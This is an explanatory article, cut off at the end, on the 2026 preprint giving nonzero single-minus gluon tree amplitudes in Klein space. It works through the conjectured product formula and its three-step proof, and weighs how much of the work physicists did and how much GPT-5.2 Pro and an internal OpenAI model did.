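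In the half-collinear regime, a group of gluons with the same *y* behaves like a single massless gluon whose λ̃ is the sum of theirs. The physicists used this to rewrite the recursion as a sum over all the ways to cut the list of gluons 1 to *n* − 1 into consecutive blocks. Each way of cutting contributes the product of a factor for how the blocks join and a factor for each block. A block's factor is itself a sum over the ways to cut up that block.

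The rewritten recursion contains only signs and no infinities, but it grows quickly. There are 2ⁿ⁻² ways to cut the list, so the number doubles with each new gluon, and many of the pieces expand into several products of signs. The three-gluon answer is the single sign sg₁₂, the four-gluon answer has two terms, and the six-gluon answer has 32.

### The formula

The answers become much simpler in the part of the half-collinear regime that the preprint calls R₁. There, ω is negative for gluon 1 and positive for all the others, so gluon 1 comes in and the rest go out. With two dimensions of time, observers can disagree about which gluons are incoming, so the condition is only that some observer sees these signs. Geometrically, if each λ̃ is an arrow in a plane, some straight line through the origin must separate arrow 1 from all the others.

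For all gluons in this region, the formula that GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured, equation 39 in the preprint, is

$$A_{1\cdots n}=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-2}}\prod_{m=2}^{n-1}\big(\mathrm{sg}_{m,m+1}+\mathrm{sg}_{1,2\cdots m}\big).$$

Each factor is the sum of two signs, the sign of [*m*, *m*+1] and the sign of [12] + [13] + … + [1*m*], so it equals 2, 0 or −2. The fraction in front contains a ½ for each of the *n* − 2 factors, so each halved factor is 1, 0 or −1, and so is their product. A bracket can also be exactly zero, but only on the boundaries where the amplitude jumps from one value to another. For six gluons, four short factors replace the 32 terms.

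Momentum conservation makes the *z* of gluon 1 the average of the outgoing gluons' *z* values, weighted by their energies. As a result, one sign in each factor gives whether *z* falls or rises from outgoing gluon *m* to its neighbour *m* + 1. The other gives whether the average *z* falls or rises from all the outgoing gluons up to *m* to all those after it. The halved factor is 1 if both fall, −1 if both rise, and 0 if one falls and the other rises. A single zero factor makes the whole amplitude vanish.

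### Four gluons, worked out

Let gluons 2, 3 and 4 each have ω = 1. Gluon 1 balances them, so its λ̃ is minus the sum of theirs. That gives it ω = −3 and a *z* equal to the average of the other three. For four gluons, equation 39 reads

$$A_{1234}=\tfrac14\,(\mathrm{sg}_{23}+\mathrm{sg}_{12})(\mathrm{sg}_{34}+\mathrm{sg}_{41}),$$

because momentum conservation again turns [12] + [13] into [41].

Take *z* = 3, 2 and 1 for gluons 2, 3 and 4. Their average is 2, so [12] = (−3)(1)(2 − 3) = 3 and [41] = (1)(−3)(1 − 2) = 3. The other two brackets are [23] = 3 − 2 = 1 and [34] = 2 − 1 = 1. All four brackets are positive, so equation 39 gives ¼ × 2 × 2 = 1, and equation 30 gives the same value, ½(1 + 1) = 1. The table shows two more cases.

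| *z* of gluons 2, 3, 4 | *z* of gluon 1 | [12] | [23] | [34] | [41] | Equation 39 | Equation 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | ¼(2)(2) = 1 | ½(1 + 1) = 1 |
| 3, 1, 2.5 | 2.17 | 2.5 | 2 | −1.5 | −1 | ¼(2)(−2) = −1 | ½(−1 − 1) = −1 |
| 3, 1, 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2 | −0.4 | 1.2 | ¼(2)(0) = 0 | ½(−1 + 1) = 0 |

In the last case, *z* rises from 1 at gluon 3 to 1.4 at gluon 4. But the average before that gap is 2, which is higher than 1.4, so the two comparisons give opposite results and the amplitude is zero.

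The second and third cases differ only in gluon 4. With the other two outgoing gluons fixed at 3 and 1, the amplitude is 1 when gluon 4's *z* is below 1, 0 between 1 and 2, −1 between 2 and 5, and 0 above 5. Most amplitudes vary smoothly with the momenta, but this one is flat, with sudden jumps where a bracket changes sign.

The two equations agree throughout the region R₁, not just for the chosen numbers. A little algebra shows that they can differ only if both sg₁₂ ≠ sg₂₃ and sg₃₄ ≠ sg₄₁. In R₁, the first condition puts the *z* of gluon 2 between those of gluons 1 and 3, and the second puts the *z* of gluon 4 between those same two values. All three outgoing gluons would then have a *z* on the same side of gluon 1's, which is impossible because gluon 1's *z* is their average.

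But the restriction to R₁ matters. Suppose gluon 4 is the incoming one, and gluons 1, 2 and 3 have ω = 1 and *z* = 0, −1 and 0. Equation 30, which holds throughout the half-collinear regime, gives −1, whereas equation 39 as written gives 0. An ordered amplitude depends only on the order of the gluons around a ring, so we can relabel them to make gluon 4 the new gluon 1. Equation 39 then also gives −1.

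With four gluons, we can relabel them so that equation 39 applies in every case except borderline ones, because a line through the origin can always separate one arrow from the other three. With five gluons, a line cannot always separate one arrow from the rest. If the five λ̃ arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon, every line through the origin has at least two of them on each side. The longer recursion still gives the amplitude in that case, but equation 39 does not apply under any labelling.

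### The proof in three steps

GPT-5.2 Pro found the pattern from cases with up to six gluons, but a pattern that holds for four cases can fail in the fifth. The preprint's proof derives equation 39 from the recursion for any number of gluons.

It relies on two quantities that describe how a list of gluons joins together, the vertex terms *V* and *V̄*. For the outgoing gluons 2 to *n*,

$$\bar V_{2\cdots n}=\prod_{m=2}^{n-1}\mathrm{sg}_{m,m+1}\;\Theta\!\left(\frac{[\,2\cdots m,\;m{+}1\cdots n\,]}{[\,m,\;m{+}1\,]}\right),$$

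where the step function Θ equals 1 if its argument is positive and 0 if it is negative. The definition of *V* is the same except for a minus sign inside each Θ. The joining factor in the recursion is *V̄* − *V*.

**Step one: *V* vanishes.** In *V*, each gap between neighbours contributes a step function that is 1 only if the two comparisons described above disagree. For *V* to be nonzero, they would have to disagree at every gap. The physicists rule this out with an identity about averages. Let *z*_L and *z*_R be the average *z* before and after a gap, Ω_L and Ω_R the total energies on the two sides, Ω the sum of both, and *z̄* the overall average. Then

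$$\sum_{\text{gaps}}\frac{\Omega_L\Omega_R}{\Omega}\,(z_R-z_L)(z_{m+1}-z_m)=\sum_{i}\omega_i\,(z_i-\bar z)^2 .$$

The right-hand side measures the spread of the *z* values. It is positive unless they are all equal, so at least one term on the left must be positive. At that gap the two comparisons agree, so the step function in *V* is zero and so is the whole product. For example, if the *z* values are 3, 1 and 1.4, the two gaps contribute 2.4 and −0.16, which add up to the spread of 2.24.

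This argument works only if every energy in the list is positive, which the region R₁ guarantees for the outgoing gluons. The preprint interprets the vanishing of *V* as a causality condition and compares it to a result from time-ordered perturbation theory, a version of the diagram method that tracks which junction comes first.

**Step two: the recursion reduces to one term.** The same argument applies to any consecutive block of two or more outgoing gluons. In the recursion, the factor for such a block is a sum of terms that each contain a *V*, so it is zero. The factor for a block of one gluon is 1. The physicists start the ring at gluon 2 so that the incoming gluon comes last and stays out of the blocks. The only way of cutting the list that contributes is therefore the one that puts each gluon in its own block. This leaves *V̄* − *V* for the full list, and since *V* is zero, the amplitude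 is *V̄*.

**Step three: rewrite *V̄* in signs.** Momentum conservation replaces the total λ̃ of gluons *m* + 1 to *n* with minus the total of gluons 1 to *m*. The numerator inside each Θ becomes [1, 2…*m*], which is the same as [12] + … + [1*m*]. A step function is also half of one plus a sign, Θ(*x*) = ½(1 + sg *x*), so each factor becomes

$$\mathrm{sg}_{m,m+1}\cdot\tfrac12\big(1+\mathrm{sg}_{m,m+1}\,\mathrm{sg}_{1,2\cdots m}\big)=\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{sg}_{m,m+1}+\mathrm{sg}_{1,2\cdots m}\big),$$

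since a sign multiplied by itself is 1. Multiplying the *n* − 2 factors together gives equation 39.

All three steps are short, and most of the difficulty is in the results they rely on. The recursion in terms of blocks depends on an extension of the two-term identity to any number of terms, which the preprint proves in an appendix. The proof takes the Fourier transform of the identity, so that the *b*'s act as energies and the fractions become step functions of time. The sum is then the derivative of a product of step functions, so its integral depends only on the product's values at the two ends.

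Guevara and colleagues used the same three steps in their graviton paper, where the sums run over branching trees instead of ordered lists.

### Checks that do not depend on the proof

Before proving the conjecture, the physicists test it against five conditions that any such amplitude must meet. One is that the answer depends only on the order around the ring, which the relabelling described above ensures. They report that the five conditions together constrain the formula in nontrivial ways and that equation 39 satisfies them all. According to OpenAI's announcement, they also verified analytically that the formula solves the Berends–Giele recursion.

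A photon carries no colour, so gluons cannot scatter off one at tree level. If a photon replaces gluon 1, the amplitudes for all the positions it could occupy among the other gluons must therefore add up to zero. This rule applies to ordered gluon amplitudes in general and is easy to test by hand. For four gluons, the amplitudes to add are those for the orders 1234, 1342 and 1423. With *z* = 3, 1 and 2.5 for gluons 2, 3 and 4, equation 39 gives −1, 1 and 0. With *z* = 3, 1 and 1.4, it gives 0, 1 and −1. Both sets add up to zero.

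The best-known check is Weinberg's soft theorem, named after the physicist Steven Weinberg. When one gluon becomes soft, meaning that its energy goes to zero, the amplitude for *n* gluons must turn into the amplitude for the other *n* − 1, multiplied by a standard factor that depends only on the soft gluon and its two neighbours. Usually this factor grows without limit as the energy falls. In the half-collinear regime, once the delta functions have gone, only signs remain. If gluon *n* is the soft one, its neighbours are gluons *n* − 1 and 1, and the factor is

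$$\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{sg}_{n-1,n}+\mathrm{sg}_{n,1}\big).$$

This is the last factor in equation 39, because momentum conservation turns [1, 2…*n*−1] into [*n*1]. The other factors, with gluon *n*'s energy set to zero, are the formula for *n* − 1 gluons. Equation 39, read from left to right, therefore builds the amplitude one gluon at a time, with a soft factor for each.

The theorem must hold whichever outgoing gluon becomes soft. This is harder to see for a gluon in the middle of the list, because its energy enters several factors. The preprint states that the formula satisfies the theorem for every gluon except gluon 1. Gluon 1 cannot become soft within the region R₁, because it must supply the energy of all the others.

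## Which steps did people do, and which did the models do?

The physicists found the problem, worked out the cases with up to six gluons, checked the result and wrote the paper. GPT-5.2 Pro turned the long expressions into short products and guessed the general formula, and OpenAI's internal model proved it. Nobody disputes that outline, but it is less clear who noticed the region R₁, where the short formula holds, and how much the physicists told the internal model before it began the proof.

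In the preprint, Guevara and colleagues describe the models' part in only one sentence. OpenAI's announcement goes through the steps by equation number. Perri Thaler reported the story for the journal Science, and the Chinese journal 科技导报 published a translation of her report, *ChatGPT助力理论物理取得新进展* (2026). *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, by Jakub Krys, gives the most careful outside reading. Krys wrote a doctoral thesis on amplitudes of this kind and worked from the preprint and a Twitter thread by Lupsasca.

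| Step | Who did it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Suspecting that the amplitudes need not vanish | Strominger, Guevara and Skinner | 科技导报, Krys |
| Computing the cases up to six gluons | The physicists by hand, mainly Guevara | OpenAI, 科技导报 |
| Finding the region R₁ | Probably GPT-5.2 Pro, with an unknown amount of prompting | Krys, Latent Space |
| Simplifying the expressions | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI, 科技导报 |
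| Guessing the general formula | GPT-5.2 Pro | Guevara and colleagues |
| Proving it | The internal model, in about 12 hours | Guevara and colleagues, OpenAI |
| Checking the formula and the proof | The physicists | Guevara and colleagues, 科技导报 |
| Writing the paper | The physicists, as far as anyone has reported | Harvard Gazette |

### The loophole

Strominger told Thaler that the group had expected to confirm its suspicion within weeks. Guevara saw how the expression for each number of gluons resembled the one before only after months of calculation by hand. Even then, the expressions were too long to work with.

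Krys thinks the mathematics behind the loophole is not very hard. The hard part was doubting the textbook result at all. Krys had learned that single-minus tree amplitudes are zero, understood the proof, and used the result for years without having a reason to question it.

Guevara and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that others had come close. In 2004 Edward Witten noted that single-minus tree amplitudes can be nonzero only at a point in twistor space, an alternative to ordinary spacetime that the mathematician Roger Penrose devised. The footnote also cites a paper from that year by Radu Roiban, Marcus Spradlin and Anastasia Volovich. Gluons at the same point in twistor space have the same λ spinor, which is the half-collinear condition. Witten's remark therefore shows where to look for a nonzero amplitude, but not its value. Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study, whom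 Guevara and colleagues thank, told OpenAI that he had been curious about these processes since he first ran into them about fifteen years ago.

OpenAI's competitor Anthropic discussed the footnote in a monthly roundup of AI in science, *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), and concluded that the key scientific insight came from people, not the model. All the accounts support that conclusion, but the roundup reads too much into the footnote, which does not credit Witten or the others with the idea that the half-collinear regime was worth investigating.

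Krys tested whether a model could have found the loophole by giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 three prompts, each run three or four times with web search turned off. In the first, Krys described the standard argument and asked whether it always holds. The model gave the usual textbook caveats, such as the nonzero amplitudes with loops. In the second, Krys added that the argument had a flaw. The model spent much longer looking for it but still missed it. In the third, Krys said that the flaw lay in a particular kinematic regime and asked for the numbers of time and space dimensions involved. With that hint, the model found the half-collinear regime in every run.

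The third prompt is a strong hint, since nobody would ask for the number of time dimensions if the answer were the usual one. Krys still thought he probably could not have found the flaw from the same prompt. The test suggests that an early 2026 model could work out the loophole once someone had pointed it to roughly the right place, but it did not look there unprompted.

### From 32 terms to four factors

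According to Thaler's report, after some preliminary attempts, the physicists asked GPT-5.2 Pro to simplify the four-gluon expression, which took about 20 minutes. They then gave it the expressions for five and six gluons, and it reduced the 32 terms of the six-gluon expression to a product that fits on one line. When they asked for a formula for any number of gluons, the model produced one within a minute or two, and its reply described the answer as obvious. SuperDataScience's English-language podcast notes, *AI Making Theoretical Physics Breakthroughs*, also use the word "obvious". The physicists worried that the model had made the formula up, so they checked it and found no mistake.

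The simplified forms, equations 35 to 38 in the preprint, help explain why the last step was so fast:

$$
\begin{aligned}
A_{123}&=\tfrac12(\mathrm{sg}_{12}+\mathrm{sg}_{23})\\
A_{1234}&=\tfrac14(\mathrm{sg}_{12}+\mathrm{sg}_{23})(\mathrm{sg}_{34}+\mathrm{sg}_{41})\\
A_{12345}&=\tfrac18(\mathrm{sg}_{12}+\mathrm{sg}_{23})(\mathrm{sg}_{34}+\mathrm{sg}_{1,23})(\mathrm{sg}_{45}+\mathrm{sg}_{51})\\
A_{123456}&=\tfrac1{16}(\mathrm{sg}_{12}+\mathrm{sg}_{23})(\mathrm{sg}_{34}+\mathrm{sg}_{1,23})(\mathrm{sg}_{45}+\mathrm{sg}_{1,234})(\mathrm{sg}_{56}+\mathrm{sg}_{61})
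\end{aligned}
$$

A physicist with these four lines could probably have guessed the general formula too. The group had spent about a year without getting that far, so the harder part was turning the long expressions into products.

Besides rearranging terms, that step required a person or a model to think of restricting the momenta, because the products are correct only in the region R₁. In the preprint, Guevara and colleagues define the region without saying where the idea came from. In its announcement, OpenAI credits GPT-5.2 Pro with the simplified forms but does not mention the region.

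Krys writes that GPT-5.2 Pro "helped identify" R₁. The quotation marks are his, so the words may come from Lupsasca's thread. The hosts of Latent Space go further and write that the model found a limiting case in which the messy results became simple. They call this case the half-collinear regime, which the physicists already had, but in a footnote they describe it as one particle decaying into all the others, which is R₁. They seem to have described the right region but used the wrong name for it. Both accounts probably come from Lupsasca, so they are not independent.

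The timings fit this version, because twenty minutes is a long time to spend on an expression with two terms unless the model was also looking for conditions under which the expression would factorise. But Thaler does not mention R₁, and a physicist may have suggested looking for a special case.

Whether GPT-5.2 Pro proposed R₁ affects how impressive the step looks. Anthropic describes the model's contribution as pattern recognition in structured symbolic expressions, which it considers useful but different from knowing where to look. It also calls the work a meaningful advance on an earlier project in which its own model, Claude, carried out calculations under close human supervision. But if GPT-5.2 Pro proposed R₁, it also helped decide where to look, within a problem that people had chosen.

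Krys objects to comparing the model to a calculator. Computer algebra programs can do such manipulations, but the user has to know which identities to apply, in what order, and how to group the terms. A wrong choice leads back to the original expression or to one just as long. Krys says this is work at the level of a PhD student, and that such work takes up much of a PhD.

### What was the internal model given?

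OpenAI and Thaler give different accounts of whether the internal model had to find the formula itself. OpenAI says the model spent roughly 12 hours "coming up with the same formula and producing a formal proof of its validity". Thaler reports that the physicists gave the model GPT-5.2 Pro's formula and asked for a proof.

Other accounts do not make clear whether the model was given the formula. The hosts of Latent Space describe a fresh session in which the prompt supplied "the context of what they previously learned", and the model reproduced the earlier result and proved it with a technique unknown to the authors. That context may have been only the recursion and the hand-computed cases, or it may have included the answer. The Harvard Gazette reported both that Super Chat solved the problem "in its entirety" and that it proved GPT-5.2 Pro's proposal correct. Anthropic wrote that the model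 "independently derived" the formula, a stronger claim than OpenAI's own, but listed only OpenAI's post and the preprint as sources.

How much the earlier conversations with GPT-5.2 Pro contributed depends on what the internal model was given. If it received only the physicists' own results, it could have gone from the 32-term expression to a proved general formula in 12 hours, without the days of prompting. If it received the formula, it did only the last step, and its agreement with GPT-5.2 Pro means very little. A prompt that named R₁ but left out the formula would still have saved the model a large part of the search. In any of these cases, whether the formula is right depends only on the proof.

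OpenAI's account is more direct, because Lupsasca wrote it and took part in the work. Thaler's is more specific about what the physicists did, but it was reported by a journalist and then translated. The preprint's statement that one model conjectured the formula and another then proved it is consistent with both accounts. It seems safe to credit the internal model with the proof, but to treat its rediscovery of the formula as unconfirmed.

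The proof impressed Krys most. With serious effort, he could just about follow all but the first of its three steps, and he put his chance of producing it without strong help at under 5 per cent. It combines knowledge from many areas of the field, and Krys thinks a person would need a team of very experienced collaborators to find it. He labels this part "AI-only" with a question mark, because OpenAI's phrase about 12 hours of reasoning does not rule out occasional nudges from the physicists.

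Mathematicians often use OpenAI's term "formal proof" for a proof written in a language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step. The preprint contains only an ordinary written argument, which Guevara and colleagues describe as a brief sketch of each step. Thaler reported that people checked the model's proof by hand.

It is also unclear how much of the surrounding mathematics came from a model. Krys attributes the recursion to the authors, which makes sense because they had computed the cases up to six gluons before the models helped. But that leaves open who derived the identity behind the recursion in the general form given in the preprint.

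### Why the missing chats matter

OpenAI did not release transcripts of the gluon work, as Krys points out. Without them, nobody outside the project can say who first suggested a special region, what the internal model's prompt contained, or whether anyone stepped in during the 12 hours. The reported times are for the attempts that succeeded, and there is no record of how many of the group's other chats produced nothing useful.

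A small hint from a person can contribute a lot to a model's solution. Anthropic gives an example from First Proof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. OpenAI tried an internal model on them, and for one problem OpenAI told the model which type of argument to use and warned it that the setup would need hard thought. A reader who saw only the finished solution would not know that a person had chosen the strategy.

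Krys suspects the physicists gave GPT-5.2 Pro very little guidance on the gluon problem, perhaps just a suggestion to look for a region where the expressions simplify. He bases this on the graviton paper, for which OpenAI did release a transcript.

### The graviton transcript

Only about 50 of the 110 pages in the transcript from OpenAI (2026) contain new derivations, though the hosts of Latent Space describe it as 110 pages of novel physics. The first 27 or so pages contain the source text of the gluon preprint, which a physicist pasted in as the opening prompt, and the model's first reply explains that paper's appendices. A draft of the graviton paper starts on page 87.

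The second prompt asked the model to generalise the gluon paper to gravity and gave it the recursion to start from:

$$F(S)=\frac{1}{P^2+i\varepsilon}\sum_{A,\,B}[A,B]^2\,F(A)\,F(B).$$

Here *A* and *B* are any two groups that together make up the set *S*. Gravitons have no colour and therefore no ordering, so the sum includes every way of splitting *S*, and the square bracket now appears squared. The prompt also listed the checks that a graviton amplitude must pass, and ended with "Good luck! You are a brilliant theoretical physicist."

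Several of the later prompts are as short as "go ahead" or "yes please do that", usually in reply to a next step the model had suggested. Krys had expected the physicists to correct mistakes and point to the right theorems, and was surprised to find almost no strong steering. He thinks the extension would have taken leading researchers weeks or months without the model, because gravity needs different theorems and checks at every stage. He understood about 90 per cent of the gluon paper but only about 30 per cent of this one.

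But some of the prompts did more than keep the model going. In its first attempt at gravity, the model guessed that the amplitude was a sum over all trees connecting the *n* gravitons, with a factor |[*ij*]| for each link. It labelled this formula as only a target that still lacked a proof, but in its next reply it presented the same formula as the result.

The formula is wrong even for three gravitons. Momentum conservation makes |[12]|, |[13]| and |[23]| equal, so the sum over the three possible trees gives 3|[12]|², while the correct answer is |[12]|. The physicist did not point this out but told the model to work out the general case before the special region, and then to check a key formula by explicit calculation. Krys's list of prompts omits the second instruction. After the longer derivation, the model got the correct value for three gravitons and withdrew its earlier guess. The correct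 sum runs over trees that connect only the outgoing gravitons, and a tree counts only if each of its links meets a condition on signs.

The physicist next asked the model to simplify this sum with the matrix-tree theorem, which the model had brought up earlier. The theorem, which goes back to Gustav Kirchhoff, turns a sum over all trees into the determinant of a single matrix. The model replied that the theorem did not apply. The theorem requires each link to have a fixed weight, but in this sum a link's weight depends on the rest of the tree.

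The physicist then asked whether further restrictions would help, "for instance a particular ordering" of the gravitons' *z* values. The model found one that did. Graviton *n* is the incoming one, so its *z* is the weighted average of the others. Under this restriction, exactly one outgoing graviton, labelled *n* − 1, has a *z* above this average, and the rest are numbered in order of increasing *z*.

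If you remove a link, the tree falls into two pieces. In this region, the condition on the link depends only on which piece contains the outlier. The trees that survive are those in which the labels rise along every path to the outlier. For five gravitons, that leaves 6 of the 16 trees. Since each link now has a direction, from the lower label to the higher, a directed version of the matrix-tree theorem applies. Its matrix has only zeros below the diagonal, so the determinant is just the product of the diagonal entries:

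$$M_{1\cdots n}=\prod_{i=1}^{n-2}\;\sum_{j=i+1}^{n-1}\big|[ij]\big|.$$

For five gravitons this gives (|[12]| + |[13]| + |[14]|)(|[23]| + |[24]|)|[34]|, compared with 44 terms in the general case. This product is a main result of the published preprint, where Guevara and colleagues single out the directed matrix-tree theorem as the new ingredient. OpenAI calls the technique "beautiful and surprising". The physicist had suggested looking for an ordering, but the model chose the region and supplied the directed theorem.

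### The draft and the checking

The physicist then asked for a complete paper that imitated the gluon preprint as closely as possible and used the same notation. The physicist also specified which results to include, corrected a soft factor by ½, left the introduction for later and allowed the model to mark doubtful steps in red. Up to this first draft, the model had spent just under five hours thinking, over ten replies.

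OpenAI calls the result "an excellent preliminary draft", but it contained at least one mistake. The full amplitude includes a factor for the particles' helicities, which the model appears to have obtained by squaring the factor for gluons. If the λ of a plus-helicity graviton doubles and its λ̃ halves, the amplitude must shrink by a factor of 2⁴. With the draft's factor it shrinks by only 2³, because the delta functions also contribute and the model did not square those. The factor in the published preprint gives the correct power. The error does not affect the product formula, but a reader could easily miss it in a polished draft.

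According to OpenAI, checking the derivations and writing them up took much of the time between the two papers. The hosts of Latent Space say that the group generated the results in less than three days and verified them for three weeks. The three weeks of checking cannot all have come after the chat in the transcript. Krys worked out from a code in the chat's web address that it began on 17 February, 15 days before the graviton preprint appeared. The two preprints appeared 20 days apart, so "three weeks" probably refers to the whole period between them.

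The date also raises doubt about whether the transcript records the initial exchange, as OpenAI says it does. In its announcement of 13 February, OpenAI had already said that GPT-5.2 had helped to extend the amplitudes to gravitons. The chat is titled "GR singmin - regenerate" and, according to a note on page 54, branched off from a chat called "GR FROM SCRATCH", which was itself a branch. The physicists may therefore have known roughly what the answer looked like when they wrote these prompts. If so, their suggestion to try an ordering of the *z* values may have been better informed than it seems, and the transcript is weaker evidence of how little guidance the model needed the first time.

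The transcript is not a complete record of the project either. Guevara and colleagues write that both GPT-5.2 Pro and an internal model "played a significant role at all stages", but it only covers the work with GPT-5.2 Pro. Krys assumes that the internal model produced much of the preprint's second and third appendices, which detail its two derivations. Neither the preprint nor OpenAI's announcement confirms that.

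## How important is the result, and what followed from it?

Lupsasca told the Harvard Gazette that the gluon formula was "the first significant discovery in theoretical physics that is done by an AI". OpenAI was more careful, announcing "a new result" without calling it a first. Harvard's Society of Fellows, in a notice about the Gazette article, attributed Lupsasca's claim to the group. The claim fails if the formula is not new, doesn't matter much to physics, or was not the first such discovery by an AI.

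The result's novelty is the easiest part to establish. Anthropic, a competitor with no reason to flatter OpenAI, called it genuinely new. In 2004 Witten said where such amplitudes could exist but not what they are, and specialists who have since worked with them, such as Brandhuber and colleagues, credit the preprint. The formula's importance is harder to judge, partly because some accounts misdescribe it.

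### Not a process inside protons

In the preprint's abstract, Guevara and colleagues limit the result to Klein space and complex momenta. In ordinary spacetime, Brandhuber and colleagues write, single-minus tree amplitudes vanish identically, which matches the textbook result. The claim in 科技导报's translation of the report in Science, that the new work shows the doubted interaction does occur inside protons and neutrons, is therefore wrong, because neither condition holds there.

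The same report describes the exception as particles travelling in roughly the same direction. In our spacetime, gluons that travel in exactly the same direction are fully collinear, not half-collinear. Rough alignment would not be enough in Klein space, because the spike exists only when the alignment is exact.

OpenAI may have encouraged the misreading. In its announcement, it said that the interaction "can in fact arise under specific conditions" and explained that the momenta must line up in a special way, but didn't mention that they can do so only in a different kind of spacetime or with complex values. Science likewise wrote in the subheading of *ChatGPT spits out surprising insight in particle physics* that the interaction "is possible after all".

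The result changes nothing for physicists who predict the outcomes of real collisions. Krys relied on the textbook zero in hand calculations and computer code, and both uses remain correct. Even in Klein space, the new amplitudes would not affect how often a collision produces a given outcome. Brandhuber and colleagues point out that these amplitudes exist only on a set of momenta with measure zero, so momenta chosen at random have zero probability of falling in it.

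An amplitude can be useful without describing anything a detector could measure. Like the new amplitudes, the single-minus amplitude for three gluons requires complex momenta or Klein space, but theorists use it as a starting point of the BCFW recursion to build larger amplitudes that describe real collisions. The new amplitudes have no comparable use so far.

### What other physicists said

Strominger told the Harvard Gazette that the findings would interest "the cognoscenti in some sub-field of theoretical physics". Other physicists have mostly been more impressed by how the group got the formula than by the formula itself.

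OpenAI published comments from two physicists beneath its announcement. Arkani-Hamed welcomed the "strikingly simple expressions" and said that simple formulas often lead theorists to deeper structures. But he also said that finding them had always been "fiddly" and that he had long thought computers might take over the job. He thought this problem was especially well suited to AI tools and hoped for a general-purpose tool that spots simple formulas. Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, went further. He called the preprint "clearly journal-level research" and was already considering what it meant for his own group's work.

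OpenAI chose these two quotations for its own announcement, so they were bound to be favourable. Craig has since become a visiting scientist at OpenAI, as the company notes in *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, a guest post he wrote in November 2026. That does not show that he had any tie to the company in February, but readers of his verdict should know about it.

Science asked its own experts about the preprint. Zvi Bern of the University of California, Los Angeles, whose earlier papers on gluon amplitudes the preprint cites, did not find the ideas revolutionary, but according to 科技导报 he did find it revolutionary that a machine could do the work. Aida El-Khadra of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign was impressed by what OpenAI's system could do. Neither expected it to take their jobs, but both mentioned a worry that language models might automate the tasks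 graduate students learn from.

Anthropic thinks the main result is that the amplitude is nonzero, and that the preprint would have been interesting even without the short formula. This counts against Lupsasca's claim, because Strominger, Guevara and Skinner had found the loophole about a year before the models helped. The formula also matters, since theorists can do much more with one line than with 32 terms, but people had already raised the question it answers.

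Krys is the most enthusiastic of the outside readers who went through the mathematics. He called the two preprints his personal "Move 37" moment, after the move by the program AlphaGo that startled Go experts in 2016. But he wrote that simplifying the long expressions would not by itself justify talk of novel results in theoretical physics. The proof and the extension to gravity persuaded him.

### The papers that built on it

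A formula's importance to a field depends largely on what others do with it. The original authors extended the formula to gravitons within three weeks. The first substantial work by others, also in March 2026, came from Brandhuber and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London, who did most of their calculations with Anthropic's Claude and checked them all.

They moved the formula to N=4 super Yang–Mills theory, an idealised relative of the theory of gluons in which each gluon has several kinds of partner particle. Theorists test ideas in it because its extra symmetry makes hard calculations manageable. A single expression, called a superamplitude, covers the amplitudes for the gluons and all their partners. In the preprint's coordinates, these amplitudes are all equal.

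Brandhuber and colleagues asked whether the theory's hidden symmetry, dual superconformal symmetry, also holds for the spikes. They needed a new proof because the usual one relies on the BCFW recursion, which doesn't capture the spikes. They wrote every sign in the formula as the sign of an expression built from sums of neighbouring gluons' momenta. They then found that inversion, the key operation of the symmetry, multiplies each expression by a positive factor, at least in the region of momenta they consider. The signs therefore don't change, so the stripped amplitude stays the same and the symmetry holds.

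The same work produced the nearest thing to a correction so far. A gluon's momentum is the product of its two spinors, so doubling λ and halving λ̃ changes nothing physical. It can, however, change the sign of a sum such as [12] + [13]. If [12] = 3 and [13] = −2, the sum is 1. Halve the λ̃ of gluon 2 and the sum becomes 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. Guevara and colleagues avoid the problem in the gluon preprint by fixing the scale of every λ in advance. Brandhuber and colleagues remove it by replacing each λ̃ᵢ with

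$$\langle r\,i\rangle\,\tilde\lambda_i,$$

where *r* is a reference spinor. When λ̃ᵢ halves, ⟨*r i*⟩ doubles, so the product does not change. In the preprint's coordinates ⟨*r i*⟩ is −1 for every gluon, and the two minus signs in each bracket cancel. Equation 39 therefore gives the same values as before. In the graviton preprint, Guevara and colleagues say that their stripped amplitude does not depend on the scale of the spinors at all, and Brandhuber and colleagues note that this is not strictly true.

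In April, *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* (2026) reached the four-gluon result by a shorter route. With the iε in place, the factor for an internal line splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{p^2+i\varepsilon}=\mathrm{PV}\,\frac{1}{p^2}-i\pi\,\delta(p^2).$$

PV, the principal value, is the ordinary fraction with the point *p*² = 0 left out. The paper replaces the internal line with a delta function, which physicists call cutting the line. The diagram in which gluons 1 and 2 merge first then gives sg₁₂sg₃₄, and the one in which gluons 2 and 3 merge first gives sg₂₃sg₄₁. These are the two terms of equation 30. Five-gluon diagrams have two internal lines to cut, and one such diagram gives sg₂₃sg₄₅sg₁,₂₃. This check did not require anyone from the February group.

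The result has had the most effect on the paper's subject, self-dual theories. Self-dual Yang–Mills theory is a simplified theory of gluons that mathematicians can solve exactly at the classical level. According to Heuveline and colleagues, single-minus amplitudes are the only tree amplitudes in it that do not vanish. If they were all zero beyond three gluons, the theory would have almost no scattering at tree level, even though its gluons interact. The preprint gave specialists a complete set of these amplitudes. Strominger listed only Harvard as his affiliation on the February preprint, but he lists OpenAI as an affiliation on this August paper.

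Miller cites the gluon preprint as the first reference in his notes on self-dual theories, and lists a further paper with Guevara and Elizabeth Himwich as forthcoming. Most of the preprint's citations come from this one area of theoretical physics, as Strominger expected.

The result might still be indirectly relevant to ordinary spacetime. Single-minus amplitudes with one loop are nonzero there, and Brandhuber and colleagues ask whether the tree-level spikes leave some imprint on them. They also suggest looking at celestial holography, where theorists routinely work in Klein space. Both ideas remain open, so it is too early to say the formula has revealed the kind of deeper structure Arkani-Hamed had in mind.

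No journal seems to have published the preprint yet, although OpenAI said in February that it was being submitted. In October 2026, *Classical solitons in anti-self-dual Yang-Mills theory* still cited it by preprint number alone, while giving journal details for other recent papers. This isn't conclusive, since reference lists often lag behind publication. The lack of a referee's approval is not a strong reason to doubt the result, because other specialists have used the amplitudes and reproduced the four-gluon case by a different method.

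### Was it the first?

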